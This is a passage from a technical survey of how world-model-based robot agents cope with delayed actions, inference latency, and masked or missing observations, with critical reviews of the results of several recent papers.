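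Giving the model the time until the next reading did not improve its predictions. The average effect was −0.0005 ± 0.0066 on a score where 0 means no better than assuming that nothing changes and 1 means perfect. This makes sense, because a fixed schedule contains no information about where the robot will be. Adding the age of a reading improved the average score in only 7 of 18 conditions, even though an old reading is weaker evidence about the present. A model that receives the recent history can probably already detect when a reading has stopped changing.

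Timing information improved predictions when timing affected the system itself. In a separate test, a simulated motor accepted a new command only when a sensor refreshed. Anand and colleagues compared pairs of runs that differed only in the time of the next refresh. A model given this time predicted 80 percent of the resulting difference in speed, compared with 33 percent for a model without it.

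## What happens when actions take effect late?

When commands reach the motors late, an agent pushing a block may know exactly where the block is but be wrong about which command is moving it. If the delay is always $k$ steps, the agent can handle it much like a fixed observation delay, by rolling the model forward through its last $k$ commands and planning from the predicted state.

If the delay varies, a newer command can arrive before an older one. Researchers usually assume that the motors run the newest command that has arrived and repeat it until a newer one comes. Some commands then run more than once and others never run. The harm depends largely on whether the agent can find out which commands ran.

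### When the agent knows the delays

*Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (Valensi, Derman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five commands, sent at steps 0 to 4 and numbered by step, whose delays are 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 steps. Commands 0 and 1 both arrive at step 5, and the newer one runs. Command 2 runs at step 6. Commands 3 and 4 both arrive at step 7, so command 4 runs. An agent that expected every command to run would wrongly predict effects from commands 0 and 3, which never run.

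The Delayed EfficientZero agent observes the current delay at every step, so it can work out which actions will run before its next one takes effect. It uses a learned latent model to predict the state after those actions, then runs a Monte Carlo tree search from that state, exploring possible action sequences and focusing on the promising ones. After each episode, the training program replaces the action the agent issued at each step in the recording with the one that ran.

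Valensi and colleagues tested Delayed EfficientZero on 15 Atari games, with constant delays of 5, 15 and 25 steps and with random delays up to those values. It had the highest average score in 39 of the 45 constant-delay conditions and 42 of the 45 random ones. This is strong evidence against ignoring the delay, as the original EfficientZero does, but weaker evidence against Delayed-Q, the other method compared. Delayed-Q uses the game itself as a perfect model, but it normally learns from a million interactions and was allowed only 130,000 here. Even so, it reached at least 85 percent of Delayed EfficientZero's score in 21 of the constant-delay conditions.

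The random delays were also fairly mild. At each step the delay had a 60 percent chance of staying the same and otherwise went up or down by one, and the agent always knew its value. A robot on a congested wireless link may face delays that change more abruptly, and it may not know how long they are.

### When the agent does not know which action is running

Whether observations or actions are delayed, the agent sees the result of a command several steps after issuing it. Valensi and colleagues describe the two kinds of delay as functionally equivalent, but Ji, Li and Shen (2026) argue in *Modeling Dynamics under Random Delays in Reinforcement Learning* that random delays affect a world model differently in the two cases.

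Late images don't permanently corrupt the training data, because the training program can put them back in the right order once they arrive. But when actions are delayed by a random amount, the recording doesn't show when each one took effect. For example, the images may show that a block turned, but not which of the last few pushes turned it. If the training program pairs the turn with the wrong push, the model learns a false effect.

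Observation delays and random action delays also differ while the agent is running. An agent with delayed observations must predict the present, but it knows which actions to feed into the rollout, whereas an agent with random action delays doesn't. Compounding errors and chance events can still make the agent wrong about the present under an observation delay, so Ji and colleagues go too far when they write that observation delays affect only training.

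The asymmetry also depends on whether the robot's motor controller logs the command it runs at each step. If it did, the training program could correct the recordings as Delayed EfficientZero does. The agent would then be uncertain only about the most recent commands, whose log entries had not yet reached it.

### Averaging over the possible actions

Without such a log, the agent can still calculate how likely each recent command is to be running. Suppose that each command independently takes 0, 1 or 2 steps to arrive, with equal probability, and that the newest command to have arrived runs. Let $r_i$ be the probability that a command issued $i$ steps ago has arrived by now. The probability that this command is running is

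$$p_i = r_i \prod_{j<i} (1-r_j), \qquad r_i = P(\text{delay} \le i)$$

because it must have arrived and every newer command must still be on its way. For the three possible commands this gives:

| Command issued | Has arrived | No newer command has arrived | Is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| One step ago | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Two steps ago | 1 | 2/3 × 1/3 | 2/9 |

The three probabilities add up to one, and the likeliest command is one step old.

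The formula that Ji and colleagues print gives different values because it sets $r_i$ to the probability that the delay is exactly $i$, which is 1/3 for every command. The results are 1/3, 2/9 and 4/27, which add up to only 19/27, or about 0.70. Rescaling them to add up to one would not help, because the newest command would then look most likely, at 47 percent instead of 33. This may be only a misprint, since the paper's text correctly defines $r_i$ as the probability that the command has already arrived.

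To predict several steps ahead, the agent must consider whole sequences of executed actions. Ji and colleagues roll the RSSM forward through each possible sequence $\tau$, weight the resulting summaries $h_\tau$ by the probability of the sequence, and draw the random part of the latent state from the average:

$$\bar h = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\, h_\tau, \qquad \hat z \sim p_\phi(\hat z \mid \bar h)$$

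The averaged result, called the expected latent state, replaces the ordinary prior during training, while the posterior comes from the image at its correct time. Averaging makes the training signal less noisy than using a single randomly chosen sequence, which would give a different prior each time.

The probability $p(\tau)$ is calculated as the product of the individual steps' execution probabilities, which treats the steps as independent. They are not independent, because if the command issued now runs at once, the motors can't return to an older command at the next step. In the example, the product still gives this impossible reversal a probability of 1/3 × 2/9, or about 7 percent.

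**Merging branches.** The number of possible command sequences grows quickly. With three possible commands at each step, there are 81 sequences after 4 steps and about 43 million after 16. Ji and colleagues therefore average all the branches every $K$ steps and start branching again from the average. With $K = 4$, a 16-step rollout needs four trees of 81 branches each. The amount of computation still rises steeply with the delay, because delays of 0 to 8 steps allow 6,561 sequences in four steps and 531,441 in six.

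Merging also discards information. Suppose the block will end up 1 cm to the left or right of its target, with equal probability. The squared distance is 1 in both cases, but it is 0 at the average position, which is exactly on the target. A critic that evaluated the average state would be too optimistic. Ji and colleagues prove that this error is at most half the variance between the branches times the maximum curvature of the evaluation function. In the example, the variance is 1 and the curvature is 2, so the bound equals the actual error of 1. A small $K$ saves computation but makes the agent average more often.

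### Does it approach performance without a delay?

Ji and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks with images as input. In the Finger tasks, a jointed finger spins or turns an object, and in the Walker tasks, a two-legged robot stands, walks or runs. Observation delays ranged from 0 to 8 steps in every setting, and the maximum action delay was 2, 4 or 8 steps. The table gives average returns over five training runs for these three settings, in that order. Extended and Latent are the Dreamer versions described earlier for fixed delays, and plain DreamerV3 learns from realigned images but does not account for late actions.

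| Task | DreamerV3 | Latent | Extended | Expected latent state, $K=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger-Spin | 121 / 82 / 55 | 146 / 95 / 64 | 133 / 99 / 67 | 154 / 109 / 74 |
| Finger-Turn, easy | 678 / 483 / 239 | 813 / 556 / 275 | 746 / 581 / 287 | 860 / 637 / 316 |
| Finger-Turn, hard | 637 / 489 / 244 | 765 / 563 / 281 | 701 / 587 / 293 | 807 / 645 / 323 |
| Walker-Run | 112 / 89 / 57 | 129 / 103 / 66 | 135 / 107 / 69 | 148 / 117 / 76 |
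| Walker-Stand | 651 / 402 / 298 | 750 / 463 / 343 | 782 / 483 / 359 | 856 / 529 / 392 |
| Walker-Walk | 418 / 259 / 120 | 481 / 299 / 139 | 502 / 311 / 145 | 550 / 342 / 159 |

The expected latent state has the highest average score in every condition, beating plain DreamerV3 by 27 to 35 percent and the better of Extended and Latent by 5 to 10 percent. Keeping the branches separate matters for this lead. When the method merged them after every step, it scored almost the same as Extended, which receives the same list of recent actions.

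As the largest action delay rises from 2 steps to 8, the method keeps between 29 and 51 percent of its return, depending on the task. On Walker-Walk, the return falls from 550 to 159. These returns do not support the paper's conclusion that the method approaches the performance of an agent without delays, and the comparison includes no undelayed agent. One appears only in the curves for prediction loss during training, where Ji and colleagues note a remaining gap.

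That is a large loss for a fairly short delay. If delays are independent from step to step and go up to 8 steps, the newest command to arrive is only about 2.5 steps old on average. The newest image is about as old, so the combined delay is about 5 steps. In Karamzade and colleagues' experiments, the Extended version still earned 822 on a Walker task with a fixed observation delay of 5 steps. The two experiments differ in other ways, but 159 is far below what Dreamer can do without a delay.

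Even the reported improvement in Walker-Walk return, from 120 ± 45 to 159 ± 47, is uncertain. If the margins are standard deviations over five runs, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

The ratios between the methods' scores are also strangely regular. Extended's score is 1.20 to 1.22 times DreamerV3's in 15 of the 18 conditions and 1.10 times in the other three. Latent's score is 1.15 or 1.16 times DreamerV3's in the same 15 conditions. Ratios from separate training runs on different tasks would normally vary far more, so the size of the gains needs independent replication.

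### Matching each action to its effect

Even a fixed action delay can harm a world model if training doesn't account for it. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that learns which parts of an image matter by trying to infer the agent's action from two successive frames. Regions that change in response to actions help with this inference, but a moving background does not. The method assumes that an action changes the next frame.

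In their test environment, a geometric shape appears over video backgrounds, and the agent's actions change its form, size and colour. They delayed these effects by 1, 2 or 4 steps and trained two versions of the model. One still used the pair of frames right after the action, while the other used the frames just before and after the action took effect. The table shows how much of the model's attention fell on the shape, which covers about 7 percent of the image, and how accurately a small network could read the shape's form and size from the latent state. All figures are percentages.

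| Delay | Frames used | Attention on the shape | Form | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right after the action | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 step | Right after the action | 44 | 39 | 48 |
| 1 step | When the action took effect | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 steps | Right after the action | 35 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 steps | When the action took effect | 76 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 steps | Right after the action | 36 | 45 | 50 |
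| 4 steps | When the action took effect | 73 | 99 | 100 |

A one-step delay is enough to spoil the representation, and choosing the right frames restores it almost completely. The damage does not grow steadily with the delay, probably because the frames right after the action are the wrong ones whether the delay is one step or four. Results for a two-step delay also varied considerably among the three training runs.

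The correction requires a constant, known delay. If the delay varied randomly, no single shift would be right for every action. Zhang and colleagues measured only the representation in this test, so the results do not show how much a delay would impair planning. The same weakness probably affects other methods that infer actions from successive states, including the Sensorimotor World Model and the penalty that Tian and colleagues add to the planner. On a robot with slow motors, both would need to pair each action with the change it caused.

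### When the agent's own computation causes the delay

So far the delay has come from the connection between agent and motors, but the agent's own computation can cause one too. If the computation takes $\delta$ seconds and the robot needs a command every $\Delta t$ seconds, the delay in control steps is

$$n = \frac{\delta}{\Delta t}$$

A model that takes 0.2 seconds to respond is 6 steps late on a robot that runs at 30 steps per second. A block sliding at half a metre per second could move almost 10 cm in that time.

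Inference latency can limit how often an agent makes decisions, whereas a slow connection can still deliver a new decision at every step, only late. An agent that needs 6 steps to compute each decision can make a new one only every 6 steps, unless it runs several computations at once. To keep the robot moving between decisions, the agent has to produce several actions at a time, called an action chunk.

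If the robot stopped to wait for each chunk, it would move jerkily and could not catch a moving object. In asynchronous execution, the robot instead continues with the old chunk while the agent computes the next one. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) describes the problems this causes.

Suppose the robot captures an image at step 0 and the new chunk of actions based on it is ready at step 6. The first six actions were meant for steps that have already passed, so the robot discards them and starts with the seventh, which is based on an observation six steps old. While waiting for the new chunk, the robot carried out six actions from the old one, and it could not have changed them even if someone had bumped the table. Switching chunks can also make the arm's motion jump. If the old chunk was taking the arm round the left side of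 the block and the new one goes round the right, switching halfway may drive the arm into the block.

### Planning far enough ahead to cover the computation

For an agent that uses MPC, the most direct remedy is to execute enough actions from each plan to last until the next plan is ready. *RT-HCP* (El Asri, Laiche and colleagues, 2025) first predicts the state that the pending actions will lead to, then plans from there. The number of actions it must execute from each plan is the number of whole control steps that fit in the computing time, plus one.

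El Asri and colleagues tested this on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to swing a hanging rod upright and balance it. The motor needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. They adapted three model-based agents to this scheme and compared them with TD3, which has no world model and is fast enough to act at every step.

| Agent | Steps planned ahead | Computing time | Actions executed per plan | Time to swing up |
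|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | – | 16 ms | 1 | 2.45 s |
| TD-MPC | 5 | 47 ms | 3 | 2.28 s |
| PETS | 15 | 156 ms | 8 | Never |
| RT-HCP | 5 | 36 ms | 2 | 1.67 s |

PETS predicted the pendulum's motion more accurately than TD-MPC did, yet it never got the rod upright. El Asri and colleagues take this as evidence that slow computation can make a controller fail even when its model is good. This is plausible because the pendulum moves a long way during eight commands without feedback. But PETS also lacks the value function that lets TD-MPC and RT-HCP estimate rewards beyond the end of a short plan, so latency may not be the only reason it failed.

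RT-HCP saves time by using a learned policy to suggest 50 of the 500 plans in each round of the search, so three rounds are enough. The value function saves more time by letting it plan only five steps ahead. To keep the predictions accurate between plans, its world model combines the known equations of the pendulum with a small neural network that corrects their errors. RT-HCP learned the task in 20 minutes of robot time, compared with 33 for TD-MPC and 53 for TD3. Its lead over TD-MPC is uncertain, because each agent was trained only once and RT-HCP's swing-up time varied by almost a second between attempts.

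### Repairing chunks from large robot policies

Large vision-language-action policies (VLAs), which usually have no world model, take longer to compute than the pendulum's controllers. Most recent work on asynchronous execution concerns these policies, but the problem is the same for a world model that produces chunks. Agouzoul compared four remedies in shared code:

- **Real-time chunking (RTC)** holds fixed the actions that will run during the computation, and makes the policy fill in the rest of the new chunk so that it continues smoothly from them. It needs no retraining but adds computation.
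- **Training-time RTC** teaches the policy to continue from committed actions, so it adds no computation when the robot is running.
- **VLASH** gives the policy the robot's predicted position at the moment when the new chunk will start.
- **A2C2** adds a small network that corrects each action just before it runs, using the newest image.

*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a world model. It predicts where the robot will be when the new chunk of actions starts, often by simple addition. If the arm is at 10 cm and two pending commands will each move it 1 cm, the new chunk should start from 12 cm. The method still uses the old image, so it does not explicitly predict where a moving object will be. However, its training pairs an old image with a later robot position and the expert's later actions, which can teach the policy to anticipate the object's motion.

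Tang and colleagues tested VLASH on Kinetix, a set of fast simulated tasks such as throwing and catching. With a delay of 4 steps, VLASH succeeded in 81.7 percent of attempts, compared with 51.2 percent for asynchronous execution with no correction for the delay. They predicted the robot's future position by running the simulator forward with separately drawn noise, which should be more accurate than a learned model's prediction.

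With VLASH, a real robot returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves. It returned none when it waited for each chunk, used asynchronous execution without a remedy, or used RTC. In a whack-a-mole game, the average scores were 28.8 with VLASH, 11.0 with RTC, 8.6 with asynchronous execution without a remedy, and 3.2 with waiting.

Tang and colleagues also report that VLASH reacts up to 11.8 times faster than a robot that waits, but this is little evidence that the position forecast helps, because any asynchronous method with the same computing time would get the same speedup. In the worst case, something changes just after the robot has captured an image. A robot that waits must finish computing from that image, execute the whole chunk and compute again, which takes 546 milliseconds on a fast chip. A robot that computes continuously needs only the two computations, which take 46 milliseconds. RTC takes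 97 milliseconds because it does extra computation.

Agouzoul found that A2C2 solved more than 90 percent of Kinetix tasks with a delay of 8 steps, while the policy without a remedy solved less than 40 percent. The next table compares the four remedies' approximate success rates on LIBERO, the simulated household tasks described earlier, with a small VLA called SmolVLA. The robot executed 50 actions per chunk, and each rate comes from 400 attempts.

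| Remedy | No delay | 20 steps of delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 10–12% |
| RTC | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time RTC, trained on delays up to 4 | 57% | 33% |
| Training-time RTC, trained on delays up to 8 | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained on delays up to 16 | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A delay of 20 steps is realistic. On the consumer graphics card that Agouzoul used for timing, SmolVLA took 405 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, which is about 20 steps at 50 steps per second.

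The results are consistent with what each method fixes. Both kinds of RTC prevent jumps, but the new chunk still depends on an old image, and the robot still can't adjust the chunk. Only A2C2 uses new images between chunks. Its correction network takes about 7 milliseconds, well within a 20-millisecond control step. A2C2 led by about 10 points at delays of 4 to 15 steps, but its 2-point lead over VLASH at 20 steps could easily be due to chance.

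VLASH's steady performance on LIBERO is an upper limit, because Agouzoul followed the setup of VLASH's developers and supplied the arm's true future position from the recordings. Adding up the pending commands does not give this position, since LIBERO describes the arm by its position but takes velocities as commands. A real robot would need a forward model to predict the future position, and a learned world model is an obvious candidate. However, its rollout would add to the delay it was meant to correct.

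RTC's score of 75 percent without a delay is also suspicious, because RTC then has nothing to repair. Another difference in the setup probably raised the score. For example, the settings list a minimum of 10 executed actions per chunk for RTC, while the general protocol is to execute 50.

VLASH is sensitive to the range of delays used in training. On Kinetix, training on delays up to 15 steps helped when the delay was 6 or more, but lowered performance by nearly 10 points at short delays compared with training on delays up to 4. Training-time RTC was much less sensitive to this range. All of Agouzoul's tests used fixed delays, so they do not show how well the remedies work when computing time varies from one chunk to the next.

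### Making the model faster

The remaining option is to shorten the computation. World action models need this most, since they combine a large video network with an action generator that produces each chunk through many small refinements. *RealtimeWAM* (Lv, Du and colleagues, October 2026) reduced the computing time of Fast-WAM from 299.7 to 12.2 milliseconds on an H100 data-centre chip. At 30 steps per second, that cuts the delay from almost nine steps to less than half a step.

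The biggest saving came from generating each chunk in one refinement step instead of ten. Lv and colleagues trained a copy of the action generator to produce in one step the result that the original reaches after ten, which reduced the computing time to 65.8 milliseconds. Skipping nine steps without this training would have lowered success on RoboTwin, the benchmark for two-armed robots, from 91.5 to 69.3 percent. The rest of the saving came from lower-level improvements to how the chip runs the networks, including running the video and action networks partly in parallel.

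The faster model succeeded in 90.8 percent of RoboTwin attempts, 0.7 percentage points below the original. The same treatment cut the computing time of a related model, Faster-WAM, from 218.9 to 16.1 milliseconds, while its success rate fell from 92.9 to 92.6 percent. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scenes, success fell from 73.6 to 73.0 percent. The models lost little accuracy, but these figures don't measure how many more tasks a robot would complete by reacting sooner.

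A faster model also can't remove delays outside the chip. Agouzoul cites estimates for the VLA π0 in which a powerful data-centre chip needs only 3.2 milliseconds per chunk. If the robot reaches that chip over a 4G connection and a slow cloud service, the total is 273.4 milliseconds, nearly all of it network time. At 50 steps per second, that is a delay of 13 steps.

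## What happens when observations are masked or missing?

Unlike a delayed image, a masked image never reaches the agent. The agent has to act on the information it still has, which depends on the kind of data loss.

| What is missing | Example | What the agent still has |
|---|---|---|
| A whole frame | A wireless link drops an image | Memory and its own past actions |
| Part of an image | The arm covers a corner of the block | The rest of the image, memory and actions |
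| A sensor | The touch sensor fails while the camera works | The other sensors, memory and actions |
| A state variable | No image ever shows the weight inside the block | Indirect evidence, if there is any |

Unlike a frame lost at random, a covered region gives some information about the scene. For example, a block that isn't visible anywhere else in the image is probably behind the robot's arm. Hidden state variables are the hardest case. They were usually missing from the training data too, so the model's latent state may not represent them at all.

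### Known gaps and blank inputs

The effect of missing observations also depends on whether the agent can detect that they are missing. If it detects that a frame was lost, it can keep the prior, as the filter for late images does while it waits.

If the camera software instead delivers a black image without warning, the encoder processes it like any other image. Because the encoder had no such images in training, its output is more or less arbitrary. In the earlier example, the prior probability that the block turned was 0.3. If the encoder's output happens to favour a turned block by ten to one, this probability rises to 3 / (0.7 + 3), or 0.81, although the black image contains no evidence about the block. The distractor squares in *stable-worldmodel* also appear without warning, but they cover only part of the image.

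A blank input does less harm when other inputs make up for it. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) set one agent's audio to zero in half of the steps of a task shared by several agents, and success fell only from 91.4 to 85.2 percent. The paper attributes the small drop to the recurrent state, which carries the earlier belief forward, but the other agents' inputs were intact and may have helped just as much.

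### How uncertainty grows during a gap

Even when the agent handles a gap correctly, it becomes less certain at every step. Let $P$ be the variance of its estimate of the block's position. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by $a$, which plays the same role as the sensitivity $L$ did earlier, and that chance adds a variance of 0.01:

$$P' = a^2 P + 0.01$$

Starting from $P = 0.01$, the standard deviation (the square root of $P$) develops as follows:

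| $a$ | At the start | After 5 missing steps | After 10 missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 1.11 |

With $a = 1$, the variance grows from 0.01 to 0.11, but the standard deviation only a little more than triples, because independent random errors partly cancel. With $a = 1.2$, each step also amplifies earlier errors. If the unit is a centimetre, the agent can probably still aim a push after ten missing frames when $a = 1$, but it may hit the wrong side of a corner when $a = 1.2$.

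A single good image removes most of the uncertainty that built up during the gap. If the image locates the block with a standard deviation of 0.1, combining it with the prior brings the estimate's standard deviation back to about 0.1 in every row. The lasting damage comes from what the agent did during the gap. When the physics is simple, good predictions can keep that damage small, as in the hoisting experiments with lost frames.

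Masking part of an input can make a model more confident even as its predictions get worse. In *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, Subramanian (2026) trained networks to forecast the forces under people's feet from just over a second of walking data, then replaced half of that second with average values. A transformer's normalised squared error rose from 0.18 to 0.61. To measure its uncertainty, Subramanian repeated each prediction eight times with different random parts of the network switched off. The variance between these predictions fell from 0.030 to 0.014, likely because a flat stretch of average values resembles an easy input. The task involved no actions or planning, but a planner that relied on this measure would be less cautious when observations were missing.

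### Covered image regions

The choice of encoder strongly affects how much a covered region harms a plan. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared four frozen video encoders of about the same size, each with the same kind of predictor and planner. All four were pretrained with masking. The two V-JEPA models learned to predict the latent features of the masked parts of a video, and VideoMAEv2 learned to reconstruct the pixels of those parts. VideoPrism combined masked prediction with matching videos to text.

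A simulated arm had to open a drawer or close a door. In the masked condition, the evaluators set 30 percent of the video to zero in blocks 16 pixels wide and two frames long. Each success rate comes from 60 episodes.

| Encoder | Clear video (%) | Masked video (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 98.3 | 50.0 | 51 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 96.7 | 21.7 | 22 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 35.0 | 0 | 0 |
| VideoPrism | 31.7 | 16.7 | 53 |

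V-JEPA 2.1 is the best choice for a robot working with masked video, but it still loses half of its performance. VideoPrism loses about the same share and starts from a much lower score. The planner also followed intermediate goal images from an expert's solution, so an agent with only a picture of the finished task would probably do worse.

A model can perform poorly on masked video even when masking hardly changes its latent state. In a separate test of action recognition with half of the video masked, VideoPrism's features kept a similarity above 0.98 to those of the clear video (1 means the same direction), but a classifier using them identified only 2.7 percent of the actions. V-JEPA 2.1's features changed much more, yet its classifier still identified 46.1 percent. Masking accounts for only part of that difference, since VideoPrism recognized only about a fifth of the actions in a similar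 set of clear videos. Even so, the test shows that evaluators should measure whether the latent state is still useful, as well as how far it has moved.

### Quantities that no image shows

Some quantities never appear directly in a camera image, unlike a covered block, which may come back into view. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, using a real robot arm and a safety filter. The filter uses a world model to predict whether the robot's next actions will break a safety rule, and replaces them with safer ones if they will.

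**The estimation gap.** In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A colour camera can show that wax has melted but does not measure temperature. With a filter whose world model received both colour and infrared images, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With colour images alone, it did so in only three. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations do not show whether the agent is currently breaking the rule.

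In a simulated version, a vehicle starts on a hot plate, and the colour image shows burns only after it has left. The filter trained on colour images learned to stop the vehicle on the plate, where it would overheat but the images would never show a burn. When trained on infrared images, the filter learned to drive the vehicle off before it overheated.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it had to avoid spilling. The camera clearly shows a spill once it happens but cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full, which creates a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model with only a camera gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once.

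The two gaps need different tests. For the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the label "safe" or "unsafe", $X$ is the observation, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines the label. In the wax task, colour images score 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. Classifier accuracy makes the difference look much smaller, at 87 percent for colour and 97 percent for infrared, because a classifier can be accurate by usually answering "safe".

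In the rice task, colour images score 0.96, so this measure would not reveal the problem. Kim and colleagues therefore also roll the world model forward for 16 steps and check whether it predicts the right outcome. Overall accuracy is almost the same with touch (98.5 percent) as without it (98.2 percent), but when the two models disagree, the one with touch is right 75 percent of the time and the one without it 25 percent.

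#### Multimodal supervision

A robot may not need the extra sensor after training. For the wax task, Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared image as well. The filter using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The extra training did not enable the model to read the temperature from a colour image. Its score on the measure above was 0.15, no better than that of the ordinary colour model. But it had learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk, so the filter chose the right action, although it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. This was good enough because lifting the pan was always the right response and lifting it early did no harm. In a task where the right action depends on the exact temperature, the same training might help much less.

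#### Conformal calibration

No training can make a camera see into an opaque bottle. For the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues instead changed how high the predicted risk had to be before the filter stepped in, using a statistical method called conformal calibration:

1. They let the robot spill rice 50 times.
2. For each spill, they recorded the highest spill probability that the model had predicted for the actions that caused it.
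3. They chose the rate of missed spills they would accept, which was 12 percent.
4. They sorted the 50 probabilities and set the threshold at the sixth lowest, so that only five of the 50 fell below it.

If a new spill is drawn from the same conditions as these 50, the probability the model assigns it is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. The chance that it falls below the sixth lowest is at most 6/51, or 11.8 percent. The method does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. It gave a threshold of 0.02 for the model with only a camera and 0.24 for the model with touch.

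The next table shows how often each filter let the robot pour, in 50 trials per bottle.

| Bottle | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full (the robot should stop) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (the robot may pour) | 18% | 60% |

Both filters allowed about as many spills as intended. But the filter with only a camera treated full and empty bottles almost alike, so it had to stop nearly every pour to be safe. Calibration limits the harm from a missing observation, but it makes the robot refuse harmless actions. The guarantee also depends on the conditions staying the same. With a different bottle or pouring style, the 50 recorded spills might no longer be a fair sample.

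### Objects behind an occluder

Hidden objects can make different plans look the same. In Occluded Push, a simulated arm has to push an object that may be behind a screen. One push might move the object within reach and another might miss it, yet both can produce the same image. Training a model mainly to predict images does little to make it represent the two outcomes differently. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, call this counterfactual collapse.

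Their remedy adds a loss term to an RSSM. From each starting point in the training data, the model predicts the results of 64 action sequences, and the simulator supplies the true outcomes, such as where the hidden object ends up. The new term moves predictions with the same outcome closer together and those with different outcomes further apart. It focuses on difficult pairs, such as two futures that look alike but end differently. After training, the planner receives no information about hidden objects.

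This raised success on Occluded Push to 74.6 percent, compared with 65.1 percent for the best of five other world models. In a maze whose corridors look alike, success rose from 67.3 to 78.9 percent. When Zhou and Zhang left out the pairs that look alike, most of the gain disappeared, and success on Occluded Push fell to 67.5 percent.

However, only the new method received the true outcomes in training. No other model was trained to predict them, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the loss term and how much from the extra information. The method also improves the agent's overall performance more than its robustness. When Zhou and Zhang made the maze's corridors as similar as possible, the new method retained 84 percent of its success rate and the best alternative retained 82 percent. They report no results for Occluded Push without the screen, so it is unknown how much the occlusion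 itself reduces performance.

### Testing inference about gaps

A planning score does not show whether an agent inferred what happened during a gap or just chose a safe action. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes WorldTest, a protocol that includes a direct test of this inference. The agent first explores a small grid world without rewards for as long as it chooses, and can reset it at any time. It then watches a new sequence in which parts of the frames are masked, and must choose the missing content of the final frame from six options.

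This task, masked-frame prediction, tests inference separately from planning. It does not depend on image quality or on how the agent represents the world, so the same test works for people and very different models. A latent world model could do the task by rolling forward through the masked frames and choosing the option whose encoding is closest to its prediction. But the score covers only the final frame, so it does not show where in the gap an error began.

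Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet and o3, on this task and two others in 43 grid worlds. People did better on all three types of task. The comparison favours people, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. Newer models may do much better.

The kind of mistake is more informative than the size of the gap. In masked-frame prediction, the models often kept applying the rules they had inferred while exploring, even after noting that the visible parts of the new sequence contradicted them. In world-model terms, they relied on the prior instead of using the new evidence to form a posterior.

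### Does masking during training help?

If masks harm an agent because they are unfamiliar, training with masks is an obvious remedy. But most studies of this idea test the trained agent on complete observations, so they show whether masked training improves ordinary planning and provide little evidence about robustness to missing data.

Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, hid a random share of the pixels at every training step, half of them on average. The encoder received the masked image and a map of the hidden pixels. They reasoned that incomplete images would force the model to learn to predict, because it could no longer rely on a clear image instead of its prior. With clear images at test time, planning improved on three of four simulated control tasks and stayed about the same on the fourth. Masks that usually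 hid most of the image, or very little of it, worked less well than a balanced mixture.

These masks poorly represent a long occlusion, such as an arm in front of the lens, which hides a large region for many steps. Islam and Huber drew a new mask at every step, so a given pixel had a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying hidden for ten steps in a row. Their largest masked blocks were also only four pixels wide, in images of 64 by 64 pixels.

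*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) masks whole objects instead of pixels. Like SlotContrast-WM, it represents a scene with slots. During training, the model receives a chosen object's state only in the first frame of the history and has to infer the object's later states from everything else. In Push-T, for example, the agent's movement helps show where the hidden block went. This should teach the model how objects affect each other, because it cannot simply extrapolate the block's own past motion.

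With complete observations at test time, the success rate on Push-T rose from 76.0 to 88.7 percent. DINO-WM reached 91.3 percent but took more than eight times as long to plan. Nam and colleagues also tried masking single slots at single moments, and masking connected stretches of slots over time, called tubes.

| Share masked in training | Whole objects | Single slots | Tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
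| 25% | 88.7 | 84.7 | 55.3 |
| 50% | 82.7 | 84.0 | 5.3 |

The shape of the mask matters more than the amount masked. Nam and colleagues suggest that random masks sometimes hide every object at once, leaving the model nothing to infer from. But tubes are not always harmful. When the same kind of model answered questions about videos of colliding objects, training with tubes worked about as well as masking whole objects. The best amount of masking also varied with the encoder. In the video task, hiding four of seven objects gave the best results with one encoder but worse results than no masking with another.

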